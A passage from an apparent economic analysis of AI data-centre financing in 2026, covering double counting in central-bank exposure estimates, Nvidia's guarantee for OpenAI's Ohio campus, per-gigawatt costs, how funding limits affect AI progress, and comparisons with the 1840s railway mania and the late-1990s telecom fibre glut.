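The Fed also adds up payments over decades without discounting them. Rent of $1 billion a year for 20 years counts as $20 billion, though about $12.5 billion invested today at 5 percent interest would cover the payments. It counts guarantees at their maximum. If there were a 10 percent chance that OpenAI failed when the Ohio guarantee was at its limit, and new tenants or buyers covered two-thirds of the guaranteed amount, Nvidia's expected loss on the $105 billion guarantee would be $3.5 billion.

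The Bank of England's estimate of more than $4 trillion is higher, but it includes debt. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) describes it as the hyperscalers' total debts plus their off-balance-sheet commitments. The Fed puts the seven companies' recorded debt at more than $800 billion. Adding that to its $3 trillion estimate gives nearly $4 trillion, so the two central banks are probably counting mostly the same obligations, even if their lists of companies differ.

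The largest American banks' exposure of close to $1 trillion overlaps with both totals. If a bank lends $5 billion to a developer that will repay it from Microsoft's rent, the loan is in the bank total and the rent is in the lease total, so adding the totals would count the same building twice. The Fed considers the banking system sound and includes the banks' AI exposures in its yearly stress test.

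Adding the $3 trillion, $1 trillion and $4 trillion together would therefore be meaningless. Even the $3 trillion may include some double counting, because if Alphabet orders chips from Broadcom and Broadcom orders the parts to make them, both orders are purchase commitments.

Yet the $3 trillion figure also excludes many of the companies most likely to fail. OpenAI's rent in Ohio and SB Energy's construction debt are missing because neither company is one of the seven. Barr worries that when investors can't tell who would bear the losses, they may sell anything connected to AI, including the debt of companies in no danger.

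### Inside knowledge, or one forecast counted several times

Nvidia defends its support by arguing that some laboratories need computing power sooner than their balance sheets and credit histories allow them to finance it, 李 reports. When a young company has large losses, Nvidia may be a better judge of demand than a bank, because it sees orders from that company and most of its competitors, often well in advance. It is also better placed than a bank to find a new tenant for an empty AI data centre, because most possible tenants already buy its chips.

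The laboratories' revenue is growing quickly too. Anthropic said in April 2026 that its annualised revenue had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. 冀文超 reports that Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's, thinks strong profits and fast sales growth still make the AI industry as a whole resilient, although competition from open models is slowly reducing its profitability.

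Critics doubt that all this confidence comes from independent judgments. Hong (2026), in *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*, asks whether the investment or the revenue came first. In Ohio, OpenAI signs a lease because it forecasts that people will pay for much more AI. SB Energy's lenders count that lease as future income, and Nvidia counts the chips as future sales. Those sales lead Nvidia's shareholders to pay more for its shares, and its high market value helps make its guarantee credible.

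Several large companies expect demand to grow, but each is relying partly on OpenAI's forecast, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem to an outsider. If that forecast has a 70 percent chance of being right, it still has a 70 percent chance after four companies have signed contracts based on it.

Suppliers' knowledge of demand has limits too. Orders depend on what customers can finance as well as what users want, and a supplier's money and guarantees let its customers finance more. The supplier also books its profit before the losses arrive, as the telephone-equipment maker Lucent discovered after lending to its customers in the 1990s. Tobias Adrian, an adviser at the International Monetary Fund, warns that these financial ties could quickly spread the effects of one company's disappointing earnings through the whole industry.

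I find the criticism more persuasive for the Ohio campus than for Amazon's deal with Anthropic. Amazon's investment covers only a small part of what Anthropic has promised to spend, and Anthropic's sales have grown fast enough that it could plausibly pay the rest. In Ohio, lenders might not have financed a project this large on OpenAI's credit alone, and Nvidia's guarantee is about twice the estimated cost of the buildings it supports.

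### Evidence from outside revenue

The two views lead to different predictions about outside revenue, meaning money from customers whom the suppliers do not fund. For example, two hypothetical laboratories each spend $30 billion a year on computing. The first gets $27 billion of it from outside customers and $3 billion from its suppliers' investments, while the second gets $9 billion from outside customers and $21 billion from suppliers. Their suppliers report the same sales, but if suppliers stopped investing, the first laboratory would have to cut its computing by 10 percent and the second by 70 percent.

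Some revenue that looks independent may not be. A start-up that pays for AI with its investors' money is a real customer, but its spending could disappear in the same downturn as the laboratory's own funding. Spending by hospitals, banks and manufacturers out of their ordinary income would be better evidence of independent demand, especially if they renewed their contracts at prices that covered the cost of the computing. Steady rents for older chips would also be evidence, because they would show that someone else wanted the capacity that suppliers had guaranteed.

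Anthropic's stock-market listing should make some of these arrangements easier to check, because the company now has to publish regular accounts and disclose important deals with large shareholders, which OpenAI doesn't yet have to do. Chipmakers and cloud companies could also report how much of their sales goes to companies they have invested in or guaranteed, which would be more useful than another estimate of their total commitments.

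The trend in supplier support should be more informative than a comparison of today's spending with today's revenue. Moody's finds that spending on computing and infrastructure is far ahead of revenue from AI applications, but this would be true early in any building boom, whether or not the customers eventually came. If Nvidia is right about demand, OpenAI's own income should make it creditworthy enough to lease later data centres with less help. If outside revenue grows slowly and each new campus needs a larger guarantee, the critics are probably right. Nvidia's option on the remaining 3.75 gigawatts in Ohio will be an imperfect test, because Nvidia might use it just to keep AMD and Broadcom out.

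## From money to computing power: how far finance sets the pace

Nvidia's guarantee helps OpenAI secure a lease in Ohio, but OpenAI gets no computing power until the site is finished and has electricity and chips. Whether more money speeds this up depends on what is scarce. If a developer has land, electricity and a chip order but no financing, a loan can get the site running months or years sooner. If chips are scarce, a new lender mostly helps one buyer outbid another.

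### What one gigawatt costs

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a one-gigawatt campus costs $41 billion, with about $28 billion going to computing equipment, $11 billion to buildings and $2 billion to additional power infrastructure. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) in August 2026, Jensen Huang, then the company's chief executive, put the cost of a gigawatt at $60 billion, up from about $30 billion five years earlier, and said Nvidia could earn $40 billion of that.

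Two other estimates are closer to Van Nieuwerburgh's. The research firm Bernstein estimated $35 billion in late 2025, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives $44 billion.

| Estimate | Computing equipment | Buildings, cooling and power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein, late 2025 | $20 billion | $15 billion | $35 billion |
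| Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026 | $28 billion | $13 billion | $41 billion |
| Epoch AI | $30 billion | $14 billion | $44 billion |
| Nvidia, August 2026 | $40 billion (its own products) | $20 billion (everything else) | $60 billion |

Newer chips explain most of the difference. Nvidia could sell about $18 billion of products per gigawatt with its Hopper chips, $25 billion with Blackwell and $40 billion with Vera Rubin, which it began shipping in August 2026. Nvidia says Vera Rubin does 30 times as much work per megawatt as the last Blackwell systems. Suppliers tend to choose flattering tests, but even a threefold gain would outweigh the 60 percent higher price per gigawatt. A given amount of computing is therefore getting cheaper, even though a gigawatt costs more.

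Buildings have become more expensive too, without a comparable gain for the buyer. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz (2026) estimates in *The AI Bullwhip* that the facility alone costs $20 billion per gigawatt, which matches Huang's total minus Nvidia's share.

The estimates are also based on different measures of power. The $44 billion figure is per gigawatt of server power. In a separate cost model, Epoch AI assumes that cooling and other support add 14 percent to the electricity the servers use. On that assumption, the same campus would cost roughly $39 billion per gigawatt of total power.

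### How long each part takes

The building and its electricity usually take longest. Huang said companies often have to secure land, power and a building shell two or three years ahead. Some sites are much faster once construction begins. Quartz (2026) reports that xAI was aiming to bring Colossus 2 in Memphis to one gigawatt in 12 months, the quickest of five gigawatt-scale sites due in 2026. Epoch AI's data, which Quartz used, counts from the start of construction, so it excludes the time spent finding land, permits and electricity. Epoch AI expected the first phase of Meta's Hyperion campus in January 2028, about three years after construction began.

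Electrical equipment can take longer to get than the building takes to construct. Makers of large gas turbines have sold several years of production in advance, and a new high-voltage line can take most of a decade. A rich developer can avoid some of the wait, as xAI did by bringing in its own gas turbines, but electricity made that way usually costs more.

Chips take months to make, but large buyers reserve them much further ahead. Amazon's cloud business agreed in August 2026 to install another two million Nvidia chips by the summer of 2028.

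Since developers do much of this work in parallel, the slowest part sets the opening date. Suppose electricity will reach a site in 30 months, the building takes 18 months and the chips take 12. Paying extra to get electricity in 20 months would bring the opening forward by ten months, while paying to finish the building in 12 months wouldn't change it.

### Where extra money raises prices

In August 2026, customers' forecasts implied that Nvidia's sales would double in the following year, but Nvidia said it had secured enough supply to grow by only about 70 percent. In November it raised this figure to 75 percent (Wheatley, 2026, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*). At that rate, sales would double about three months later than customers wanted, even if investors offered those customers more money.

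Even that growth comes partly from higher prices. Nvidia's biggest customers have heard that servers with its chips will cost over 15 percent more from early 2027 because of memory prices, according to *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%* (Stanciuc, 2026). If all of Nvidia's prices rose by 15 percent, 75 percent more revenue would mean only 52 percent more hardware of the same kind.

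Memory is the clearest example of what happens to the extra money. Nvidia described "extreme pricing conditions" and expected them to reduce its gross margin from 75 percent to between 71 and 72 percent. The shortage is largely a result of AI construction. Memory makers can't build a new factory in a few months, so they move existing capacity to whoever pays most. *New report warns AI data center boom squeezes memory-chip supply* (McGreevy, 2026) describes a warning that this could make phones, computers and cars more expensive. AI companies with more money do get more memory, but much of it would otherwise have gone to other buyers.

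Tunguz argues that such shortages move slowly from one component to the next. Graphics chips ran short in 2023, when renting one of Nvidia's H100 chips cost more than $9 an hour. Memory followed in 2024 and 2025, ordinary processors in late 2025, and hard disks and data center buildings in 2026. More money for chips can therefore just shift the shortage to another part that nobody ordered enough of.

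Labour is another limit. A developer can hire electricians away from another site by paying more, but training a new electrician takes about four years.

Some of the unmet demand for chips may not be real. Tunguz's title refers to the bullwhip effect, in which small changes in final customers' demand become larger swings in orders further up a supply chain. A buyer who expects to receive only 80 percent of an order has a reason to ask for 125 percent of what it needs. Nvidia also benefits if investors think its sales are limited only by how many chips it can make.

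In June 2026, Amanda Lynam of Goldman Sachs wrote that forecasts of hyperscalers' capital spending were growing considerably faster than actual data-centre construction. Inflation doesn't explain the whole gap, because companies pay for some equipment before building starts and newer chips cost more per gigawatt.

### How early orders increase later supply

High prices and firm orders give suppliers a reason to expand. A memory maker can borrow to build a factory if it trusts a three-year order, but if it expects the boom to end next year, it will take the high prices without expanding. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said the company's supply commitments fall mostly within the first three years and give it confidence in its growth forecast. Huang said Nvidia had told suppliers the same thing it told shareholders about the coming year, so they could all plan for the same volume.

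Money offered in 2026 probably affects computing power more in 2028 or 2029 than in 2027. Who offers it also matters, because suppliers are likely to trust an order from Amazon more than one from a start-up that has not yet raised the money, unless a stronger company backs the start-up.

Extra capacity can also arrive fairly quickly where sites are ready. Nvidia expected the neoclouds it supplies to finish 2026 with eight gigawatts, up from about three a year earlier.

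### Why access to credit matters more than its price

Suppose a gigawatt costs $44 billion, including $30 billion of computing equipment, and its owner borrows $40 billion. Each extra percentage point of interest costs the owner $400 million a year. If the equipment lasts five years, it loses $6 billion of value a year, 15 times as much. At Huang's higher prices, an owner who borrowed the same share would pay about $550 million a year for each extra percentage point, while the equipment would lose $8 billion of value a year.

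Epoch AI's cost model puts the total yearly cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at about $8.5 billion, including a return on the money invested. That rises to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts only three years and falls to about $7 billion if it lasts seven. Each extra percentage point of interest adds about $400 million a year, or about two-thirds of the electricity bill, which is roughly $590 million under the model's assumptions. Moving from an optimistic to a pessimistic view of chip life therefore raises the owner's yearly cost by as much as adding 15 percentage points of interest would.

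Rental income matters even more than the interest rate. OpenAI's contract with Oracle reportedly works out at $13 billion a year per gigawatt. At that rent, each month of delay costs the owner about $1.1 billion, as much as the extra percentage point of interest would cost over two years and eight months. An owner who expects strong demand will therefore accept a higher rate to open sooner. If the owner expects rents to fall by a third, they won't build even if the rate drops by a point.

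Being refused part of the loan does more damage. If lenders offer $30 billion instead of $40 billion, an owner with $4 billion of its own can pay for only about three-quarters of the campus. Offering a higher rate may not help, because many funds limit how much they will lend to any one company. Goldman Sachs expects these limits to restrict lending somewhat more as the same few hyperscalers keep selling bonds.

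A small rise in interest rates can still stop a project that is barely profitable. If rent exceeds all costs by $300 million a year, another $400 million in annual interest turns the profit into a loss. Higher rates also affect buildings more than chips, because their owners borrow for longer. Raising the rate from 6.5 to 7.5 percent increases the yearly payment on a 20-year loan by about 8 percent, but on a five-year loan by less than 3 percent.

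### How funding tightened in 2026

The credit market as a whole did not tighten much. Brill notes that American companies issued $1.9 trillion of bonds in the first eight months of 2026, almost 30 percent more than a year earlier. At the end of November, the average credit spread on investment-grade bonds (the extra yearly interest they pay over safe government bonds) was still below 0.8 percentage points.

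Lenders became choosier about AI borrowers in particular. Brill cites Oracle's widening spreads as an example of what happens when a company's need for money starts to raise questions. Earlier in the year, PIMCO (2026) observed that very large bond sales were testing investors' appetite for long-dated AI debt. A borrower selling that much debt has to offer a concession, a slightly higher yield than its existing bonds pay. By autumn, high-yield data-centre developers were selling new bonds below face value, which also raises the buyer's return.

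On 30 October, S&P changed its outlook for Meta's credit rating from stable to negative but kept the rating at AA−. Estrada (2026), in *S&P's negative outlook on Meta underscores the risks*, reports that S&P expects Meta to have negative free cash flow of $22 billion in 2026, $71 billion in 2027 and $39 billion in 2028. Meta's leverage, or debt relative to earnings, could rise from 0.1 in 2025 to above 1.0, the limit for its current rating, in 2027. Leases for data centres account for much of the increase. S&P also thinks Meta has fewer ways to earn money from AI than rivals that rent computing power to laboratories. Meta replies that AI is already increasing users' engagement and advertisers' returns.

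The warning should have little direct effect on what Meta builds. A negative outlook means that S&P might lower the rating within two years, and a one-step cut would leave Meta comfortably investment grade, according to IANS's *S&P turns negative on Meta credit-rating outlook over AI spending concerns* (2026). S&P itself expects Meta's capital spending to grow from $140 billion in 2026 to more than $225 billion in 2027. If Meta borrowed the whole $71 billion it may need in 2027 and paid half a percentage point more for it, the extra interest would be $355 million a year, equal to about 14 hours of capital spending at the 2027 rate.

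Share prices moved much more than borrowing costs. Alphabet's shares had their worst day on record in late October after the company reported a second consecutive quarter of negative free cash flow. Nvidia's shares fell for a week in November after Huang resigned amid a personal scandal, then rose more than 4 percent in late trading when the company reported its results. The Bank of England describes "repeated swings" in what investors expect AI companies to earn, and partly blames uncertainty about how fast data centres will be built.

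A hyperscaler can mostly ignore a bad week on the stock market because it isn't selling shares to pay for construction, but a laboratory has less protection. OpenAI reportedly cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion. At Oracle's price, that $10 billion would have rented three-quarters of a gigawatt for a year. If OpenAI cut the target because investors were reluctant, the cut is one of the more direct signs that tighter funding could reduce computing power, although OpenAI could make up the difference with loans or sales revenue.

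### Projects short of money and projects short of power

One way to tell whether finance is holding up a project is to ask whether it could go ahead if somebody supplied the missing money tomorrow. Oracle's New Mexico campus could not, because its electricity was late. QTS probably could have used the money it decided not to borrow. But a smaller deal, or a switch from bonds to a bank loan like Nebius's, is much weaker evidence that finance limits construction than an abandoned building would be.

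The categories overlap, since a power delay can make lenders nervous, as Oracle's did. Brill says lenders now prefer finished projects to ones under construction. A developer whose permit arrives six months late may therefore have to pay more for its loan, and it may be impossible to tell which problem caused the rest of the delay.

The market strategist Ed Yardeni argues that limits on capital, power and political support could make the boom last longer. If builders can't do everything at once, they are less likely to build far more than customers need and then stop altogether.

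### How much a loss of funding could slow construction

Customers want more chips than Nvidia can make, so some customers could stop buying before its output fell. If customers want $200 of products and Nvidia can deliver $175, it can lose an eighth of the demand and still sell everything it makes.

Nvidia expects roughly a quarter of its business in the coming year to come from laboratories that it supports with its own balance sheet. If these laboratories lost all their funding, they would stop buying chips worth about $44 of Nvidia's planned $175 in sales. Other customers would take some of those chips. Sales would fall to about $156 if all the unmet demand came from these other customers, and to about $131 if none of it did. Sales would then be 11 to 25 percent lower than planned, which is a delay of two and a half to six months at 75 percent growth a year.

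This is a rough estimate for one chip company over one year, and it assumes customers' forecasts are accurate. The delay could grow in later years, because suppliers that lost a quarter of their expected orders would probably postpone new factories. Other lenders might also pull back from AI after such a failure. The loss would be far more serious for the laboratories, even if Google and Amazon quickly found a use for the chips.

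More finance can do little to increase the world's total supply of AI chips over the next year, but a large enough withdrawal of finance would reduce that supply fairly soon.

### From computing power to capability

Laboratories use computing power to train models, run the experiments that lead to better methods, and serve customers. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train the most advanced models had grown by four to five times a year. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

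METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures capability with a "time horizon". A model has a 50 percent time horizon of one hour if it succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. This horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, predicts that limits on computing power will slow this growth somewhat, but that more investment in algorithms will make up for part of the slowdown.

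Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tried to estimate how much. Their model says that the time horizon depends on "effective compute", which is the amount of computing used in training, C, multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, A. Better algorithms come from experiments, which use an amount of computing E, and new ideas may become harder to find as the easy ones run out. After a while, the growth rates settle into a simple relationship:

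growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

where λ measures how much extra experiments help and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. If training and experiments grow at the same rate, then

growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research computing

where γ measures how strongly the time horizon responds to effective compute. Since the time horizon and OpenAI's research computing had both grown at steady rates, Whitfill and colleagues conclude that γ was constant. Halving the growth of computing then halves the growth of the time horizon. For example, if research computing grows twofold a year instead of fourfold for two years, capability ends up about a year behind.

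Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant using two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each containing models with nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. A single slope for all the models and tests explained about 91 percent of the remaining variation in time horizons, and 95 percent after a correction for models trained on an inefficient mix of size and data. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times as much training compute with the same algorithms would make the time horizon 2.8 times as long. The gains levelled off slightly at the top, and Whitfill and colleagues do not consider evidence from two families decisive.

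### How many years a slowdown might cost

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its computing budget, as reported in September 2025. These projections imply that growth will continue at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then slow. The forecast assumes that the slower rate continues after 2030, and that the amount of computing a dollar buys keeps rising as it did from 2018 to 2025.

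On these assumptions, AI that can do one-month tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that can do them with 80 percent reliability arrives seven years later than it would on the old trend. More difficult milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them must come after the slowdown begins. If the returns to computing diminish, as the levelling off may indicate, the delays get longer. In one version of the model, even AI that can do one-week tasks arrives seven years late, compared with two in the main forecast.

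OpenAI has since arranged far more computing power, including the Ohio campus, so the slowdown may come later than the forecast assumed. The forecast also counts only computing for research and development. A laboratory that rents fewer chips because money is short could keep its experiments going by serving fewer customers, though it might cut research instead if it needed the customers' money to pay for the chips.

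### When AI improves the algorithms

The model's most contestable assumption is that computing power is the only limit on progress in algorithms. This assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without needing more chips. If that happened, a shortage of money for new data centres might hardly slow AI progress.

Whitfill and colleagues also sketch a version in which research depends on workers as well as computing. Using estimates for OpenAI, they find that halving the growth of computing would then reduce the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50. The two figures are close because OpenAI's staff grows only 1.6-fold a year.

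In the same version of the model, if growth in computing power fell from fourfold to twofold a year, the research workforce would have to grow almost sevenfold a year to keep progress at its old pace. A laboratory could not hire people that quickly, but it might reach such growth for a time by running more and better copies of an AI researcher. The calculation assumes that extra workers can largely substitute for experiments. If every good idea still needs a large test on thousands of chips, extra workers would help much less.

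*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* predicts substantial automation of AI research once time horizons reach tens of hours. A one-month task is longer, at roughly 170 working hours. So the longest delays in Whitfill and colleagues' forecast are for milestones that AI may reach only after it has begun to do much of the research, when the forecast is least reliable.

In August 2026, the stock analyst Ben Reitzes told Nvidia's Jensen Huang that self-improving AI was "apparently" going very well at OpenAI and Anthropic. Huang replied that it would further increase demand for computing. He has a commercial interest in that claim, but the argument is reasonable, because AI systems that do research also run on chips. A laboratory short of money would have to choose between running more of these systems and giving the ones it had enough computing power to test their ideas.

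## Railways and telecoms: earlier construction booms built on expectations

British investors funded railways ahead of demand in the 1840s, and American telecom companies and their lenders did the same with internet cables in the late 1990s. Most of them were right that the technology would change the economy, but a great many still lost money.

### Britain's railway mania

The first modern passenger railway opened between Liverpool and Manchester in 1830. A boom in new lines followed in the mid-1830s, and a much larger one began in 1843. Railway companies needed Parliament's permission to force landowners to sell, so parliamentary records show how quickly the plans grew. Parliament authorised 91 miles of railway in 1843, 805 in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846, according to Andrew Odlyzko's *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010).

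Spending on British railway construction peaked in 1847 at about £44 million. Odlyzko estimates that this was 7.3 percent of GDP and more than twice what Britain spent on its armed forces. Campbell's *Bubbles and Leverage* (2010) uses an older estimate of 6.7 percent of GDP. Both figures are about twice Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate for the whole American data-centre pipeline, which is 3.6 percent of US GDP a year.

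Railway share prices peaked two years before construction spending did. *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (Campbell and Turner, 2012) reports that an index of railway shares stood at 1,984 in August 1845, fell 18 percent by the end of November, and reached 673 in April 1850, a total fall of 66 percent. But companies spent more on construction in 1850, near the bottom of the market, than in any year before 1845. They had sunk so much money into half-built lines that finishing them for a small return seemed better than abandoning them.

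Parliament authorised about 9,400 miles of railway between 1844 and 1847. The network grew by about 4,500 miles between 1844 and 1850, so less than half of the approved mileage was open by then. Only some of the rest opened later.

### Shares that investors bought in instalments

A new railway company typically asked for a deposit of about 10 percent of a share's full price. It collected the rest in instalments, known as calls, as construction went on. Someone with £100 could therefore put down £10 on a £100 share in each of ten companies and owe another £900.

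Part-paid shares also made small changes in value look like huge profits. If investors decide that a £100 share will be worth £107 once fully paid, a share on which the owner has paid £10 and still owes £90 should sell for about £17. The owner has made 70 percent on a 7 percent rise. Campbell found that new railway shares in 1845 gained an average of 107 percent on their first day of trading, after subtracting the market's movement. He estimates that the gain would have been between 3 and 7 percent if investors had been required to pay in full at the start.

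At the end of 1845, the stock market listed 186 new railway companies that planned to raise a total of £158 million. Their shareholders had paid in £15.6 million, enough to fund about 18 of them. The companies called on shareholders for further payments mostly between 1846 and 1848. In the week of a call, the company's shares fell by an average of 9.7 percent relative to other railway shares. Over five weeks the average fall was 4.7 percent, so part of the first week's fall was probably temporary, caused by people selling in a hurry to raise cash.

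Some investors stopped paying and gave up their shares, more often when a share was worth less than the next instalment. In effect, they could walk away just as the owner of the $50 billion campus could if its loan were secured only on the campus. Hyperscalers' leases that have not yet started also resemble the railways' calls for instalments, because they commit a company today to payments that fall due during or after construction. However, hyperscalers have far more income to pay with than individual railway investors had.

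### Why the railways disappointed their owners

Odlyzko argues that railway investors suffered from a collective hallucination. British railways took in about £6 million in 1845. To earn the profits investors expected from all the planned construction, railways would have needed about £60 million a year by 1850 or 1852, more than a tenth of national income. They actually took in £15 million in 1852.

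He attributes the losses to several errors that compounded one another. Construction cost about 50 percent more than planned. Running costs took about half of revenue instead of 40 percent, and revenue was 30 to 40 percent lower than forecast. The companies had officially forecast profits of only about 7 percent of the money invested, so there was little room for error.

Promoters who planned a line at £100 with a 7 percent profit needed revenue of £11.67 a year, because they expected running costs to take 40 percent of it. If revenue was 35 percent lower and running costs took half of it, the profit was £3.79. If the line also cost £150 to build, its owners earned about 2.5 percent a year, while British government bonds paid around 3 percent.

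Forecasters known as "traffic takers" had estimated demand by counting the people and goods already moving along roads and canals. Their method had worked very well for the lines of the 1830s. Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, describes the 1830s boom as both wildly speculative and profitable for investors, which helps explain why people trusted the next one. The traffic takers' forecasts for the new lines of the 1840s were much too high, yet investors came to regard the traffic takers as too cautious.

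The railway mania had many critics, but most focused on whether Britain could finance it. In July 1845, *The Times* asked where all the money would come from, and supporters replied that a poorer Britain had found more than £100 million a year to fight Napoleon. Hardly anyone asked the more important question of whether enough passengers and freight would use the lines, and many critics believed that the lines would be profitable once they were finished.

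The £60 million is Odlyzko's reconstruction, not a published forecast, and it assumes investors wanted profits of about 10 percent on a very large network. In the 85 prospectuses Campbell examined, promoters promised dividends averaging 7.9 percent. He calculates that new railway shares needed to pay only about 5.3 percent to match the return on other shares. Investors may therefore have expected much less than £60 million, although even £30 million would have been twice what they got.

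### How naive the investors were

Campbell and Turner studied lists of people who had subscribed to new railways, which Parliament printed in 1845 and 1846, and found that merchants supplied 31 percent of the money. Women and clergymen together supplied 1.2 percent, which casts doubt on the popular story that widows and clergymen lost their savings to clever insiders. The 3,248 people who invested both early in the boom and near its peak supplied almost half of the total, and each invested in nearly six companies on average.

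These lists probably understate the role of small investors. The 1846 list, which covers the peak of the boom, includes only people who subscribed at least £2,000 to a railway, when a lower-middle-class family like the Brontës lived on about £200 a year. The lists also leave out anyone who later bought shares from the original subscribers. Campbell and Turner's records for the Great Western Railway, an established company, include later buyers. In those records, women and other inexperienced investors were more likely to buy at high prices and then lose money, while merchants were more likely to gain.

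Still, the insiders seem to have believed in what they were selling, much as Masayoshi Son does. Members of the committees that promoted new railways supplied 18.5 percent of the capital for the railways they promoted, and 32.4 percent of the capital for all the new railways. They tended to pick railways that did worse than average in the long run.

This is consistent with Odlyzko, who counts Charles Darwin and John Stuart Mill among the investors who got it wrong, because experienced people can share an error. Campbell (2012), in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, disagrees with him more directly. He compared established railways with other large companies in each of 417 weeks. Railway shares looked overpriced in 80 of those weeks, but the difference disappeared once he accounted for dividend growth over the next few years. He concludes that investors forecast the near future well but the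 distant future badly, and priced shares sensibly given their expectations.

Campbell's method uses dividends that companies paid later as a stand-in for what investors expected, so it cannot show that anyone foresaw them. It also deals mainly with railways that were already running, whereas the boom was mostly in building new ones. Campbell and Odlyzko agree that long-term forecasts were wrong but differ over whether investors could have known better. Odlyzko has a good case that they could have, since the science writer Dionysius Lardner had worked out by 1846 that the industry as a whole would earn poor profits.

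### The network that Britain got

Railway investors in 1845 were roughly right about how large the industry would become, but they expected it to reach that size two generations too early. Enthusiasts that year imagined a network of 20,000 to 30,000 miles by about 1850. Britain's railways had passed £100 million in annual revenue by 1905, and the network reached 24,000 miles in the early 1920s.

In *Are bubbles good, actually?* (Harford, 2025), the historian William Quinn says that funding railways through a bubble left Britain with a badly designed network that still causes problems. Much of continental Europe planned its lines centrally. Odlyzko (2016) accepts that the British system was wasteful but doubts that planners in the 1840s would have done better, because few of them understood how people would use railways.

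Quinn also thinks a bubble does less harm when banks stay out of it, as they mostly did in the 1840s. Britain still had a financial crisis in 1847, and a parliamentary committee listed the scale of railway investment among the causes.

### The claim that internet traffic doubled every hundred days

In 1996 the US Congress opened telephone markets to more competition, just as the public was starting to use the web. Over the next few years, more than a dozen companies built long-distance networks of optical fibre, thin glass strands that carry data as light. Many relied on a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing about 12.5-fold a year.

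In *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Yochi Dreazen traces the first formal mention of the claim to 1997, when it was made by the chief scientist of UUNet, an internet provider owned by the telecom company WorldCom. The US Commerce Department repeated the claim in a 1998 report, and Dreazen found that WorldCom was its only source. However, TaoSecurity's blog post *Words Matter* (2003) points out that the report cites a phone interview with someone at the market research firm J.D. Power. Both could be true if the interviewee was passing on WorldCom's number.

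People Dreazen spoke to said UUNet routinely counted the capacity of its cables as traffic. WorldCom later said the figure had always referred to capacity and denied intending to mislead anyone.

Two AT&T researchers, Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, had already measured the real growth rate. *The size and growth rate of the Internet*, published in October 1998, before most of the building, reported that traffic was roughly doubling each year.

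*Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) tracks American internet traffic through the 1990s. Traffic grew almost tenfold a year in 1995 and 1996, so the famous claim that it doubled every 100 days was nearly true then, but growth later slowed. The main American networks carried about 1,500 terabytes in December 1996 and between 20,000 and 35,000 in December 2000, an increase of 13 to 23 times. Doubling every 100 days would have multiplied traffic by almost 25,000 over the same period.

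Simple arithmetic should have discredited the claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months. Coffman and Odlyzko calculated that if it had done so from the end of 1994, every American internet user would have been receiving about five megabits per second around the clock by the end of 2000, when few homes had a connection that fast.

They also found that users did not always fill new capacity immediately, contrary to popular belief. When Britain's academic network doubled the capacity of its link to America in May 1998, it announced that usage had risen quickly to nearly fill the new link, but its own statistics showed that traffic had grown by less than a third.

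### How the claim entered investment plans

In an April 1998 report on the network builder Level 3, Jack Grubman, a well-known telecom analyst at Salomon Smith Barney, compared bandwidth to an attic. He wrote that however much there was, "it will get used". An investor who believed this had no need to ask how many other companies were laying cable along the same route.

Many engineers knew at the time that the claim about Internet traffic growth was false. In 2010, Odlyzko asked members of a network operators' mailing list what they had thought of it and summarised the answers in a message, *off-topic: summary on Internet traffic growth myths*. Those who had worked for large providers since the early 1990s were sure by the late 1990s that it was false. They kept quiet in public, partly out of loyalty to colleagues and partly because the claim helped them win budgets.

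AT&T's internet business had been telling customers that internet traffic was growing tenfold a year. At a meeting in late 2000, Odlyzko persuaded its managers that the true figure was about twofold. AT&T's own traffic was growing about fourfold, so the company was gaining customers rather than losing them. Many people at the meeting seemed disappointed, because saying they were falling behind had been a good way to get money from head office.

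A real shortage also made the claim more believable. Traffic growth slowed in 1997 partly because equipment makers could not deliver enough capacity. When they caught up, capacity grew very quickly, and anyone who confused capacity with traffic thought the boom was continuing. AI investors could make a similar mistake when chips are scarce, because chip sales then depend on how many chips factories can make as well as on user demand.

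Suppliers lent customers money to keep orders coming. In 1998, the equipment maker Lucent agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a young company that offered businesses high-speed wireless connections, so that Winstar could buy and install Lucent's equipment. Lucent counted the equipment as sales. In 2001 it refused to lend more, and Winstar went bankrupt that April. Lucent lost a customer and much of the money it had lent. Nvidia's guarantee for OpenAI's campus in Ohio carries the same danger.

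### Unused fibre and what became of it

By 2002, companies were using only 2.7 percent of the fibre installed across the United States, according to figures Dreazen cites from the research firm TeleGeography. That number exaggerates the waste, because most of the cost of laying a cable is in digging the trench, and a company that is already digging may as well add extra strands. But prices for capacity had fallen by an average of 65 percent a year over the previous two years, or 88 percent in total.

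Most of the long-distance data carriers filed for bankruptcy, and WorldCom collapsed amid accounting fraud. Level 3's shares lost more than 95 percent of their value, though the company survived and started buying weaker rivals. Companies that came out of bankruptcy had shed their debts and could charge even less, which threatened competitors that were still paying theirs.

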